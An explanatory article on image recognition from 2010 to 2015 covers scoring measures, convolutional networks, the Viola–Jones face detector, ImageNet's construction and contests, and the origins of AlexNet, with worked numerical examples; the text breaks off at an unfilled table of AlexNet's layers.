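# Image recognition from 2010 to 2015: from finding faces to writing captions

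## The recognition tasks, their scores and the basics of neural networks

Image recognition is the branch of computer vision that names what a picture shows. Image search uses it, as do phones that sort photographs by face and self-driving cars that detect other cars. Between 2010 and 2015, the field's main method changed from rules written by people to neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. In that time, the share of pictures that the best programs got wrong on the standard test fell from more than a quarter to under 4%. Researchers also moved from naming one object to writing a sentence about a whole scene.

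### One photograph, three tasks

Suppose a photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee in a park while a woman watches. A program for image classification chooses from a fixed list of categories and returns the name of the main object, such as "Border collie", usually with a few runner-up guesses. A program for object detection returns separate boxes around the dog, the frisbee and the woman, each with a category and a confidence score. A program for image captioning returns a sentence, such as "A dog jumps to catch a frisbee in a park."

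The classifier's label would be the same if the dog were asleep. The detector's boxes give positions but say nothing about catching. The caption includes the action, but it has no single correct wording, which makes captioning the hardest of the three tasks to score. (Automatic scores such as BLEU and CIDEr compare the machine's sentence with sentences that people wrote for the same picture.)

The difficulty of these tasks depends a lot on the photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) point out in *Microsoft COCO* that a web search for "bike" mostly returns bikes in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the frame. They suspected that the programs of the time worked fairly well on such pictures but poorly on objects that were in the background, half hidden or surrounded by clutter. Their collection of everyday scenes has an average of 7.7 labelled objects per picture, compared with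 3.0 in ImageNet, the much larger collection used for the field's main yearly contest.

### What the computer receives

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the program receives 1.44 million numbers, and no single number identifies an object in the picture, such as a dog.

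If the photographer takes a step to the left, almost all the pixel values change, although the dog is the same. All the values are lower at dusk. When a brown dog stands on dry grass, the values barely change across its outline. Dogs also vary, and Li and Krishna (2022) note in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that a program has to give the same answer for a German shepherd, a poodle and a chihuahua, from the front or the side, running after a ball or standing still in a bandana.

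Comparing a new picture with labelled ones, pixel by pixel, and copying the label of the closest match works badly. To show why, Li and colleagues make three altered copies of a portrait, one with parts of the face blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, though a person would barely notice the shift. A useful program therefore has to compute something from the pixels that stays roughly constant when the camera, light or background changes, but still differs between a dog and a cat.

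### Scoring a classifier

The usual score for classification is the top-5 error from the ImageNet contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. The contest has 1,000 categories and more than a million pictures. Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture has exactly one label. If a picture contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled "strawberry", a program with only one guess could correctly name the apple and be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allow five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label.

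Suppose a program produces these answers for three pictures:

| Label | The program's guesses, most confident first | Match in five? | First guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, pomegranate | yes | no |
| Border collie | Border collie, collie, sheepdog, corgi, husky | yes | yes |
| sunglasses | seashore, sandbar, sarong, umbrella, towel | no | no |

Its top-5 error is one in three, or 33%. Its top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, is 67%. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

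Top-5 error is a generous measure, because a program that ranks the right category fifth gets full credit. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried top-1 error and a third measure, under which mistaking a dog for a container ship is penalized more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog, and the entries ranked in the same order under all three. But when a program has a top-5 error of 5%, its first answer can be wrong considerably more often than one time in twenty.

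### Scoring a detector

A predicted box almost never fits an object exactly, so detection is scored by intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a dog is 100 pixels square and the program draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, which gives an overlap of 0.67. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the box counts as a hit. If the box is 40 pixels off, the overlap drops to 6,000/14,000 = 0.43 and the box counts as a false alarm. A second box around a dog that the program has already found also counts as a false alarm.

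This threshold is hard to meet for small objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an object 10 pixels square inside a predicted box 20 pixels square. The overlap is only 100/400 = 0.25, even though the box is off by about five pixels in each direction, the average error of human annotators. The contest therefore lowers the threshold for objects smaller than about 25 pixels square, which make up 5.5% of the objects in its validation pictures.

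Once every box is marked as a hit or a false alarm, we can calculate precision, the share of the program's boxes that are hits, and recall, the share of the real objects that the program found. For example, a program might return five "dog" boxes for test pictures that contain four dogs in total. From most to least confident, the boxes are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Keeping only the two most confident boxes gives a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4. Keeping four gives 3/4 for both. Keeping all five lowers precision to 3/5 and leaves recall at 3/4.

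Average precision does not require picking a cut-off. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021), a survey, defines it as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, each dog accounts for a quarter of the recall axis. Precision was 1, 1 and 0.75 when the program found its first, second and third dogs, and the dog it missed adds nothing, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all categories. If the same program scored 0.41 on frisbees, its mAP over the two categories would be 0.55, which researchers often write as 55%. This is not the percentage of pictures the program gets right, and it cannot be compared with a top-5 error.

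### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network turns pixel numbers into category scores through layers of simple arithmetic. The basic operation is a weighted sum: multiply each input by a number called a weight, add up the results and add a constant. The Stanford lecture works this through for a picture of just four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. One set of weights gives the score for "cat":

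$$0.2 \cdot 56 - 0.5 \cdot 231 + 0.1 \cdot 24 + 2.0 \cdot 2 + 1.1 = -96.8$$

A second set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, so the program would output "dog". Whether this output is correct depends on the weights.

A single layer of weighted sums can only divide its inputs along straight lines. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of largely AI-written lecture notes with runnable code, shows this with points of one class that form a ring around points of another. The best straight line a search found put 74.2% of the points on the correct side. Adding a second layer of sums does not help by itself, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Networks therefore put a non-linear step between the layers, commonly one that replaces every negative number with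 zero. With this step and four sums in the middle layer, Birchfield's network classified every point correctly.

Training sets the weights. It starts from small random values and a collection of labelled examples. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's answers are. If the network gives the correct category a probability *p*, for instance, the loss can be −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. Calculus then supplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

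$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a network with a single weighted sum gives a probability of 0.3 that a picture shows a dog, and the picture does show one. For a weight whose input was 2, the slope is (0.3 − 1) × 2 = −1.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.14, which raises the probability for that picture. In a network of many layers, the chain rule carries the error back from the last layer to the first, a procedure called backpropagation. Each step normally uses a small random batch of pictures, perhaps 32 or 256, since the whole collection would not fit into memory.

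A network with a low loss on its training pictures may still do poorly on new ones. Birchfield trained a network to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. It reached 100% accuracy on those 12 but 72.7% on 150 new images. The loss on the new images fell until the 277th of 400 passes through the training data and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. The network had memorised its examples, including their noise, which is called overfitting. More varied data can help. Flipping and slightly rotating the 12 images to make 20 copies of each raised the accuracy on unseen images to 95.3%. Overfitting is also why a contest has to score programs on pictures whose labels the entrants have never had.

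### Convolution and pooling

A network in which every sum includes every pixel is poorly suited to photographs. Each sum needs a separate weight for each pixel, and after learning to detect an edge in one corner, the network must learn it again for every other position. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the whole picture. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products.

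Here is a well-known edge filter applied to a grid that is dark (0) on the left and brighter (10) on the right:

```
     picture              filter          output

 0  0 10 10 10
 0  0 10 10 10         -1  0  1         40 40  0
 0  0 10 10 10    *    -2  0  2    =    40 40  0
 0  0 10 10 10         -1  0  1         40 40  0
 0  0 10 10 10
```

In the top left position the filter covers three columns, two of zeros and one of tens. The left pixels and the middle weights are zero, so only the right column contributes to the sum, which is 1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40. One step to the right the sum is again 40. At the last position the filter is entirely on the bright side, so the left column's −40 and the right column's +40 add up to 0. The sum is large only where there is an edge. The output is 3 by 3 because a filter of width 3 fits into a row of 5 pixels at only three positions.

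This calculation has two properties that help with the difficulties of raw pixels. The filter's weights sum to zero, so a uniform change in brightness, such as adding 50 to every pixel, leaves the output unchanged. And if the edge moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it, so the row 40 40 0 becomes 0 40 40. Birchfield tested how much the second property helps by training two networks on shapes near the centre of an image and testing them on shapes near the corners. The ordinary network got 73.3% right and the convolutional one got 100%.

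A person designed the filter above, but in a convolutional network the filter weights start out random and gradient descent adjusts them like any other weights. A layer contains many filters, and each filter produces its own grid of responses.

Pooling then shrinks these grids. The most common form, max pooling, divides a grid into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each. A block with the rows 0 40 and 0 40 becomes 40, and so does a block with the rows 40 0 and 40 0, so shifting an edge by one pixel within the block doesn't change the result. Pooling therefore also discards the edge's exact position.

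Stacking these steps lets later layers respond to larger patterns. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. After one round of pooling, a 3 by 3 filter in the second layer draws on 8 by 8 pixels of the original picture, and it can combine the first layer's responses to edges to detect corners or curves. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, report that first-layer filters often come to detect slanted edges and contrasting colours, while deeper layers tend to respond to structures such as eyes and letters.

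Nearly all photographs contain edges and textures, so what a network learns on one task can help it with another. Pretraining means training a network on a large task first, and fine-tuning means continuing the training on a different task with less data, usually in smaller steps. Birchfield tried this with only 15 photographs each of cats and trucks. A network that started from random weights averaged 63.6% on new pictures, while one pretrained to tell aeroplanes from cars and then fine-tuned on the cats and trucks averaged 76.7%.

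Contest entrants also relied on ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions they averaged. If three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, the ensemble's probability is 0.53. The more the networks' mistakes differ, the more averaging helps, but running several networks multiplies the computation needed for each picture.

### The years 2010 to 2015 in outline

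The percentages are the winners' top-5 error rates in the ImageNet contest. The figures for 2010 to 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2014 and 2015 come from Birchfield.

- 2010: The contest runs for the first time. The winning team uses hand-designed features, which are summaries of patches of pixels computed by rules that people wrote (28.2%).
- 2011: Refined versions of the same approach bring a small gain (25.8%).
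- 2012: A convolutional network wins (16.4%). The runner-up, still using hand-designed features, has an error of 26.2%.
- 2013: Most entrants switch to convolutional networks, and an ensemble of them wins (11.7%). The contest adds object detection, with 200 categories.
- 2014: The classification error falls again (6.7%), and the best detection score almost doubles within the year. Lin and colleagues publish COCO.
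- 2015: The winning error reaches 3.57%. Conference papers present programs that write captions by joining a convolutional network to a recurrent network, which produces a sentence one word at a time.

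## Before 2012: cameras that found faces and hand-designed features

By the end of 2010, ordinary compact cameras drew a box around each face on the screen before the photographer pressed the shutter. *Face, smile and blink detection* (Lawton, 2010) described boxes that appeared quickly and reliably and followed people as they moved. The camera then set focus and exposure for the face. This is object detection with a single category, faces, and it did not identify whose face was in the box.

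Nikon announced face detection for three Coolpix models in February 2005 and called it an industry first, in a press release reproduced in Goldstein's *Nikon Face-priority AF Introduced* (2005). The feature worked only in portrait mode and only on people facing the camera, and Nikon warned that sunglasses could make it fail. A second Nikon release, *The New Face of Photography* (2005), gave a limit of three faces per scene. By 2008, advertisements for face detection were hard to miss, according to Popular Photography's *McNamara Report* (2008), and Canon was demonstrating a camera that tracked nine people. The magazine's columnist took dozens of pictures with a $310 Canon and found that focus and exposure were right for one person who stood fairly close and faced the lens, but worse for groups at mixed distances. The columnist hoped that later cameras would also find faces turned to the side.

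### The Viola–Jones detector

Nikon's first models used software from Identix, a biometrics company, and Nikon did not explain how it worked. The best-known face detection method was one that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. *A Survey of Recent Advances in Face Detection* (Zhang and Zhang, 2010) begins its review of the field with this method and credits it with making face detection practical in digital cameras and photo software.

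The main advantage of the Viola-Jones face detector was speed. In Viola and Jones (2001), *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, it processed 15 small grey pictures a second on a 700 MHz desktop computer, without using colour or movement. Most of the details below come from a longer account, Viola and Jones (2004), *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*.

The detector slides a square window of 24 by 24 pixels across the picture and checks at each position whether the window contains a face. It then enlarges the window by a quarter and repeats the scan, for 12 sizes in all. Almost none of the windows contain a face, so the detector's speed depends on how quickly it can reject those that show only, say, wall or sky.

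**Rectangle features.** The detector decides whether a window contains a face by comparing the brightness of different areas. A rectangle feature adds up the pixel values in one rectangle and subtracts the sum for the rectangle next to it. On most faces, the band across the eyes is darker than the band across the upper cheeks. If each band has 50 pixels, and the average value is 60 at the eyes and 110 at the cheeks, the difference is 50 × (110 − 60) = 2,500. On an evenly lit wall, it is close to zero. Other features compare three or four rectangles. A window of only 576 pixels has about 160,000 possible features, counting all positions and sizes.

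**The running-sum table.** Adding up every pixel of every rectangle would be slow. The program therefore goes through the picture once and builds a table in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left, including the pixel itself:

```
   picture           running sums

 5  5  5  5          5  10  15  20
 5  1  1  5         10  16  22  32
 5  1  1  5         15  22  29  44
 5  5  5  5         20  32  44  64
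```

To sum the four dark pixels in the middle, the program takes the entry at their bottom right corner (29), subtracts the entry for everything above them (15) and the entry for everything to their left (15), and adds back the corner that both subtractions removed (5), which gives 4. A rectangle of 200 by 200 pixels also needs just four entries, so a large window takes no more computation than a small one, and the program never has to resize the picture.

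**Boosting.** Each feature is cheap, but calculating all 160,000 for every window is not. Viola and Jones used boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, to select a small number. Here a weak classifier is one feature with a threshold, such as "face if the cheeks exceed the eyes by more than 1,000". Training starts from windows that people have labelled as face or non-face, each with a weight. The program tries every feature with every threshold and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error, *ε*. It then multiplies the weight of every correctly classified example by

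$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and starts another round. Suppose the best feature has an error of 20%, so that *β* is 0.25. The examples it got right held 80% of the weight and now hold a quarter of that, 20%, which equals the share of the examples it got wrong. The mistakes thus make up half of the total in the next round, and the next feature has to be good at them. At the end all the chosen features vote. Each vote counts for log(1/*β*), which is 1.39 for a feature with an error of 20% and 0.41 for one with an error of 40%.

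The first feature that boosting selected compared the eyes with the cheeks, and the second compared the eyes with the bridge of the nose. With 200 features, the classifier found 95% of faces and raised a false alarm on one in 14,084 other windows. Even that rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms on one of the test collections, which had 507 faces and 75 million windows. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per picture, and adding features to improve it would have made it slower.

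The solution was to split the work into a cascade of stages. The first stage uses only the two features above, with a threshold low enough that nearly every face passes, but it still rejects about half of the other windows. Windows that pass go on to a stage with ten features, which rejects 80% of non-faces, and then to stages with 25, 50 and more. A window that fails any stage is not processed further.

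Suppose there are ten stages, and each keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and lets through 30% of the non-faces. Then

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad 0.30^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

The cascade keeps about 90% of faces and passes about six non-faces in a million. No single stage has to be very selective, since each can let through three non-faces in ten. The cascade also rejects most non-faces early. Out of a million windows without a face, 300,000 reach stage two and 90,000 reach stage three, so the average one goes through only 1.4 stages.

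The multiplication is valid only if each stage achieves its rates on the windows that reach it, and these get harder as earlier stages reject the easy ones. Viola and Jones therefore trained each new stage on the false alarms of the stages before it. They collected these from 9,500 pictures without faces, which contained about 350 million windows. They also used 4,916 faces that a person had boxed by hand.

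The finished detector had 38 stages and 6,060 features, but on the test collection it calculated only about ten features per window on average. It ran about 15 times faster than an implementation of an earlier neural-network detector by Henry Rowley and colleagues. On a handheld computer with a weak processor, it processed two pictures a second, which helps to explain why cameras could soon detect faces too.

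### Faces the cameras missed

In December 2009 a video showed the webcam of a Hewlett-Packard laptop turning to follow a white woman and then staying still for a Black colleague. Hewlett-Packard replied that its software used "standard algorithms" to measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might fail when there was too little light in front of the person (The Register, 2009). This contrast closely matches what the first two features of the Viola–Jones detector measure. On dark skin in a dim room, the difference such a detector relies on can be so small in the recorded image that it is lost in the camera's noise.

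Other brands had similar trouble. In January 2010, Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* reported that two new Sony cameras tended to ignore people with dark complexions in a test. It also described a Nikon Coolpix that kept displaying "Did someone blink?" when Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother photographed each other smiling with their eyes open. The Nikon had found their faces, but a separate step wrongly classified their eyes as closed. Such software often shrinks the picture before analysing it, so an eye may be only a few pixels wide. The maker then has to choose between missing half-closed eyes and giving false warnings for narrow ones.

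These reports show that the failures happened, but not how often. The makers would not explain why the problems were still there when the cameras went on sale, and the engineers Time interviewed disagreed about how to fix them. Training on more varied pictures was an obvious option, but one engineer pointed out that it would not help if the camera could not capture the necessary detail.

### Why the method did not extend to thousands of objects

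Viola and Jones presented their method as a general one for objects, but it suits faces unusually well. Almost all faces have the same parts in the same places when seen from the front, so a rectangle that covers the eyes of one face will also cover the eyes of another. A dog may be curled up, running or seen from behind, so no rectangle in the window would reliably cover its head, and chairs don't all share the same set of parts. Rectangle features are also coarse. Viola and Jones note that they capture only vertical, horizontal and diagonal structure.

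Another obstacle was the amount of data and training time required. The face detector needed nearly 5,000 roughly aligned examples, and the full cascade took weeks to train on one computer. At that rate, 1,000 categories would need five million hand-drawn boxes and 1,000 separate cascades, or more if each side view needed its own. Li and Krishna describe the same dilemma for hand-designed templates in general. A useful template has to reflect a large variety of pictures, but a person cannot take so many into account when designing one.

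### Turning a photograph into one long vector

To sort pictures into many categories, researchers gave up on fixed layouts. They described small patches of each picture, summarised the descriptions in a single vector (a list of numbers), and trained a simple classifier on these vectors.

The descriptions were hand-designed features, most often David Lowe's SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) or the similar HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). Both start from the gradient, an arrow at each pixel that points towards the brighter side and is longer where brightness changes faster. SIFT divides a patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells. In each cell it adds up the arrow lengths in each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. At the vertical edge of a door, nearly all the length falls into one direction, while in fur it spreads over many.

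This handles several of the problems with raw pixels. Adding 50 to every pixel leaves the arrows unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles the length of every arrow, and SIFT cancels this by rescaling the 128 numbers to a standard total length. If an edge moves by a pixel within its cell, the totals hardly change. Lowe designed the calculation by hand, and it is the same for dogs, teapots and churches.

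A photograph yields thousands of patches, and the number varies between pictures, but a classifier needs a vector of fixed length. An early solution came from text analysis, where a program can sort documents by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order, as ENS Lyon's lecture slides *Bag-of-features for image classification* explain. To get "visual words", researchers grouped the descriptors from many pictures into clusters of similar ones and treated each cluster's centre as a word. For a new picture, the program assigns each patch to the nearest centre and counts the patches at each one. With 1,000 centres, every picture becomes a vector of 1,000 counts.

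Counting visual words loses detail. In a simplified example, each descriptor is a single number and there are two visual words, at 10 and 20. One picture has patches with the values 9, 12, 12 and 21, and another has 8, 9, 10 and 19. Both get the counts (3, 1). The Fisher vector also records how the patches differ on average from the centre of their cluster. In the first picture, the patches near 10 average 11 and the patch near 20 is 21, so both offsets are +1. In the second picture both are −1, which distinguishes the two. A real Fisher vector stores average offsets for every number in the descriptor, along with how widely the patches spread, and it divides each patch among several nearby clusters. The resulting vectors are very long. A results page from the contest, ImageNet (2012), describes an entry that used 1,024 clusters and produced vectors of about 135,000 numbers.

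The last step was usually a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of the vector, as in a single-layer network. There is one SVM for each category, trained to separate that category from all the others. Its loss for one picture is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\,s)$$

where *s* is the weighted sum and *y* is +1 if the picture belongs to the category and −1 if it does not. A teapot that scores 0.4 on the teapot SVM has a loss of 0.6, and one that scores above 1 has no loss, so training concentrates on pictures near the border. To name a new picture, the program computes all the scores and returns the five highest. A straight border is a crude tool, but Akata, Perronnin and colleagues explain that it can separate the categories when the vectors are long enough, and it is cheap enough for large collections.

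Only this last step learned anything from the labels. If the descriptors discarded a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, no later training could recover it. Convolutional networks, which learn their own features, already existed, but few people used them for ordinary photographs.

### The deformable parts model and PASCAL VOC

A single vector for a whole picture does not give the position of an object. The leading detector of the time, the deformable parts model, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and three colleagues set out in a 2010 paper, went back to the sliding window but made the template flexible. It had a coarse template of gradient histograms for the whole object and several finer ones for its parts, and each part could move away from its usual place at a cost:

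$$\text{score} = \text{whole} + \sum_{\text{parts}} \max_{\text{position}} (\text{match} - \text{cost of moving})$$

Suppose a window scores 1.2 against the whole-bicycle template. One wheel is in its usual position and adds 0.9. The other is farther away because the camera was at an angle. It also scores 0.9, but the model subtracts 0.3 for the shift, so it adds 0.6 and the total is 2.7. A rigid template would check only the usual position, where the second wheel might score just 0.1. Nobody had to label the wheels in the training pictures, because training alternated between finding the best position for each part with the current templates and adjusting the templates to those positions. Separate versions of the model covered front and side views.

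Researchers tested such programs on PASCAL VOC, a European competition held yearly since 2005. Its 20 categories included aeroplane, bottle, cow, sofa, potted plant and a single category for all dogs. In 2010 it had 19,737 pictures, few enough for a small group to annotate carefully. Larger collections were rare, and according to the 2010 paper *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, very few collections had many pictures for more than 200 categories. Some researchers also inserted the detected objects into fixed sentence patterns, which produced stilted captions in 2010 and 2011.

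### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, and her collaborators wanted a collection of images closer in scale to what a person sees. Li and Krishna cite an estimate that a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database in which psychologists had grouped English words by meaning and arranged them in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal.

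For each category, the team sent queries to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team varied the wording. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the team searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The translated searches also brought in different photographs.

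Many of the results were wrong, so people had to check them. Princeton undergraduates began the work, but they would have taken far too long. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, and about 50,000 workers from 167 countries helped between 2007 and 2009. Each worker read a definition and clicked on the candidate pictures that matched it.

Several workers judged each picture, because people make mistakes and disagree. Confirming that a picture shows a cat takes only a few votes, but confirming that it shows a Burmese cat takes more, perhaps five. For each category, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures and used the results to calculate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until the confidence was high enough. An independent group checked 80 categories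 and found that 99.7% of the accepted pictures contained the object. This figure does not measure what else is in a picture, and later audits of the labels were less favourable. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

Li and Krishna recall that their emphasis on data was "fairly contrarian" in the early 2000s, when most of the field was trying to improve its algorithms. The majority view was reasonable. Programs still made many errors with 20 categories, so it was not obvious that adding thousands more would help, and many of the best methods were too slow for a million pictures. Li and Krishna replied that even the best algorithm would generalise poorly from data that did not reflect the real world. Their project's success may have biased their account, but the first contests did confirm that existing methods needed a lot of re-engineering to work at this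 scale.

### The contests of 2010 and 2011

The organisers drew 1,000 categories at random from ImageNet, removed the most obscure and made sure none included another, so "dog" could not appear alongside "whippet". Entrants received 1.26 million labelled training pictures and 50,000 more to check their progress, and were tested on 150,000 new ones. The organisers' slides, Berg, Li and Deng (2010), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, record more than 150 registrations but only 11 teams that submitted results.

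A team from the electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois won with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Its first guess was right for 52.9% of the pictures. Xerox's European research centre came next with 33.6%, the University of Tokyo had 44.6%, and the weakest entry had 78.7%.

The NEC team's winning entry used the standard pipeline, as *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) explains. They described patches of three sizes with HOG, which captures shape, and with local binary patterns, which capture texture by recording which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it. (Russakovsky and colleagues list SIFT instead of HOG.) The NEC team encoded each descriptor both as a mixture of about 20 nearby visual words and as its offset from the nearest word, much like a Fisher vector. Using different settings, they produced six vectors for each picture, the longest with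 262,144 numbers. They then trained SVMs on each of the six sets and combined the scores as an ensemble.

The team's main contribution was to make this feasible. One computer would have needed between 27 and 208 days to compute a set of vectors, depending on the settings. The team divided the work among 20 machines and finished each set in two days or less. Training was even harder, because an SVM program that took an hour on PASCAL VOC would need 6,000 hours, or 250 days, for 50 times as many categories and 120 times as many pictures. An existing program that the team tried on a reduced set of vectors had produced nothing useful after two weeks. They replaced it with a form of gradient descent that updates the weights after every picture and outputs their running average. Five passes through the data were usually enough.

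Accuracy varied widely between categories. Averaged over all entries, the error was 12% for odometers, 18% for lunar craters and 21% for monarch butterflies, but 87% for paintbrushes, needles and weasels and 92% for logwood, a tree. The best entry did much better on the easy categories. *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010) reported 99.3% accuracy on odometers. These results fit the method, because an odometer or a monarch's wing has a distinctive pattern that fills many patches and looks much the same in every photograph. A needle covers few patches, so most of the vector describes the background.

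In 2011 Xerox won with an error rate of 25.8%, ahead of the University of Amsterdam with 31.0%. Xerox had also used Fisher vectors the year before. Its winning entry compressed very long vectors with product quantization, which cuts a vector into short pieces and replaces each with the number of the most similar piece in a small table. If a piece has eight four-byte numbers and the table has 256 entries, one byte replaces 32. The SVMs were again linear, one for each category. Xerox's error rate was 2.4 points lower than NEC's the year before, but the comparison is only approximate because the organisers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories.

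The organizers had replaced categories such as "New Zealand beach", which had no clear outline, to prepare for a new trial task. In this task, a program also had to draw a box around one example of the object it named. This was meant to test whether programs had learned what the object looks like and not merely its usual surroundings. Only two teams entered. Xerox was better at naming objects, but it got the category or the box wrong in 56.5% of pictures, against 42.5% for Amsterdam, which had searched for likely object regions before classifying them.

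## 2012: a neural network wins the ImageNet contest

A team of three from the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a convolutional network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, wrote the program, and the network later became known as AlexNet after him. Ilya Sutskever, also a graduate student, had pushed for the project, and Geoffrey Hinton supervised it. Their best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from the other teams, all of which still used hand-designed features.

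### Earlier convolutional networks

Most of AlexNet's design was more than twenty years old. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, where some cells respond to edges at a particular angle and later cells to more specific patterns. The network's layers alternated between detecting a small pattern at every position and responding if that pattern appeared anywhere in a small neighbourhood, much like convolution followed by pooling. But it learned without labels, so its training did not favour filters that tell one category from another.

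Yann LeCun solved this problem in 1989 by training a similar network with backpropagation on handwritten digits. LeCun had worked with Hinton in Toronto for a year before moving to Bell Labs, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, and by the mid-1990s banks were using the technology to read cheques. Digits are much easier to recognise than photographs because there are only ten categories and each picture contains a single figure on a plain background.

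Neural networks did not consistently beat other methods on ordinary photographs, and by the 2000s few vision researchers used them. In a 2017 prologue to their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Looking back, they write that deep networks had disappointed people since the 1980s because the networks needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had.

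Graphics cards did much of the computation. A graphics processor (GPU) draws a game by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. A convolutional network needs the same kind of work because it applies each filter at thousands of positions. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its graphics cards for work other than graphics. Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used CUDA to train a convolutional network about 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Between May 2011 and September 2012 their networks won four image contests, including one on traffic signs.

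GPU-trained convolutional networks had already beaten their rivals in public before AlexNet did. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum, the historian Hsu (2025) argues that these wins did not change the field because the image datasets were small. A vision researcher could accept that networks were good at recognizing traffic signs and still doubt that they could recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

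### How the team came to enter

In 2011 Hinton asked colleagues what it would take to convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley and a sceptic, said Hinton would need good results on the real-world photographs the field used, and suggested PASCAL VOC. Hinton objected that it had too few pictures to train a large network, so Malik pointed to the ImageNet contest, which had more than a million. The contest was a fair test for both sides because outsiders had chosen the pictures and kept the answers secret, and the best groups in the field were competing.

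Sutskever had arrived at the same contest independently. Krizhevsky had already written a fast GPU program, cuda-convnet, and used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Sutskever believed that networks would keep improving with more data and saw that this program could handle ImageNet. He later called this "a highly non-obvious realization at the time" in Quartz's *Inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate Silicon Valley*. Hinton resisted at first because people would need to label every picture for the network, and he wanted networks that learned without labels.

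Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house. He spent about six months adjusting and retraining it to match the best existing scores, and another six to reach the result the team submitted. Hinton told Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and added that he himself got the Nobel Prize.

### The layers of AlexNet

AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning each sum includes every output of the previous layer. The program first shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central square and subtracts the average of the training pictures. It uses no hand-designed features such as SIFT or HOG.

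The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and 11 high. A filter covers all three colours, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. It moves four pixels at a time, and on an input 227 pixels wide it therefore fits at

$$\frac{227 - 11}{4} + 1 = 55$$

positions a side. (The paper gives the width as 224, which does not divide evenly. The figure of 227 is the one that produces the 290,400 outputs listed for this layer in the 2017 reprint, since 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400.)

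The remaining sizes are calculated the same way. A pooling window that is three wide and moves two steps at a time fits at (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27 positions. In layers 2 to 5, the program adds a border of zeros so that the filters do not shrink the grid.

| Layer | Calculation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
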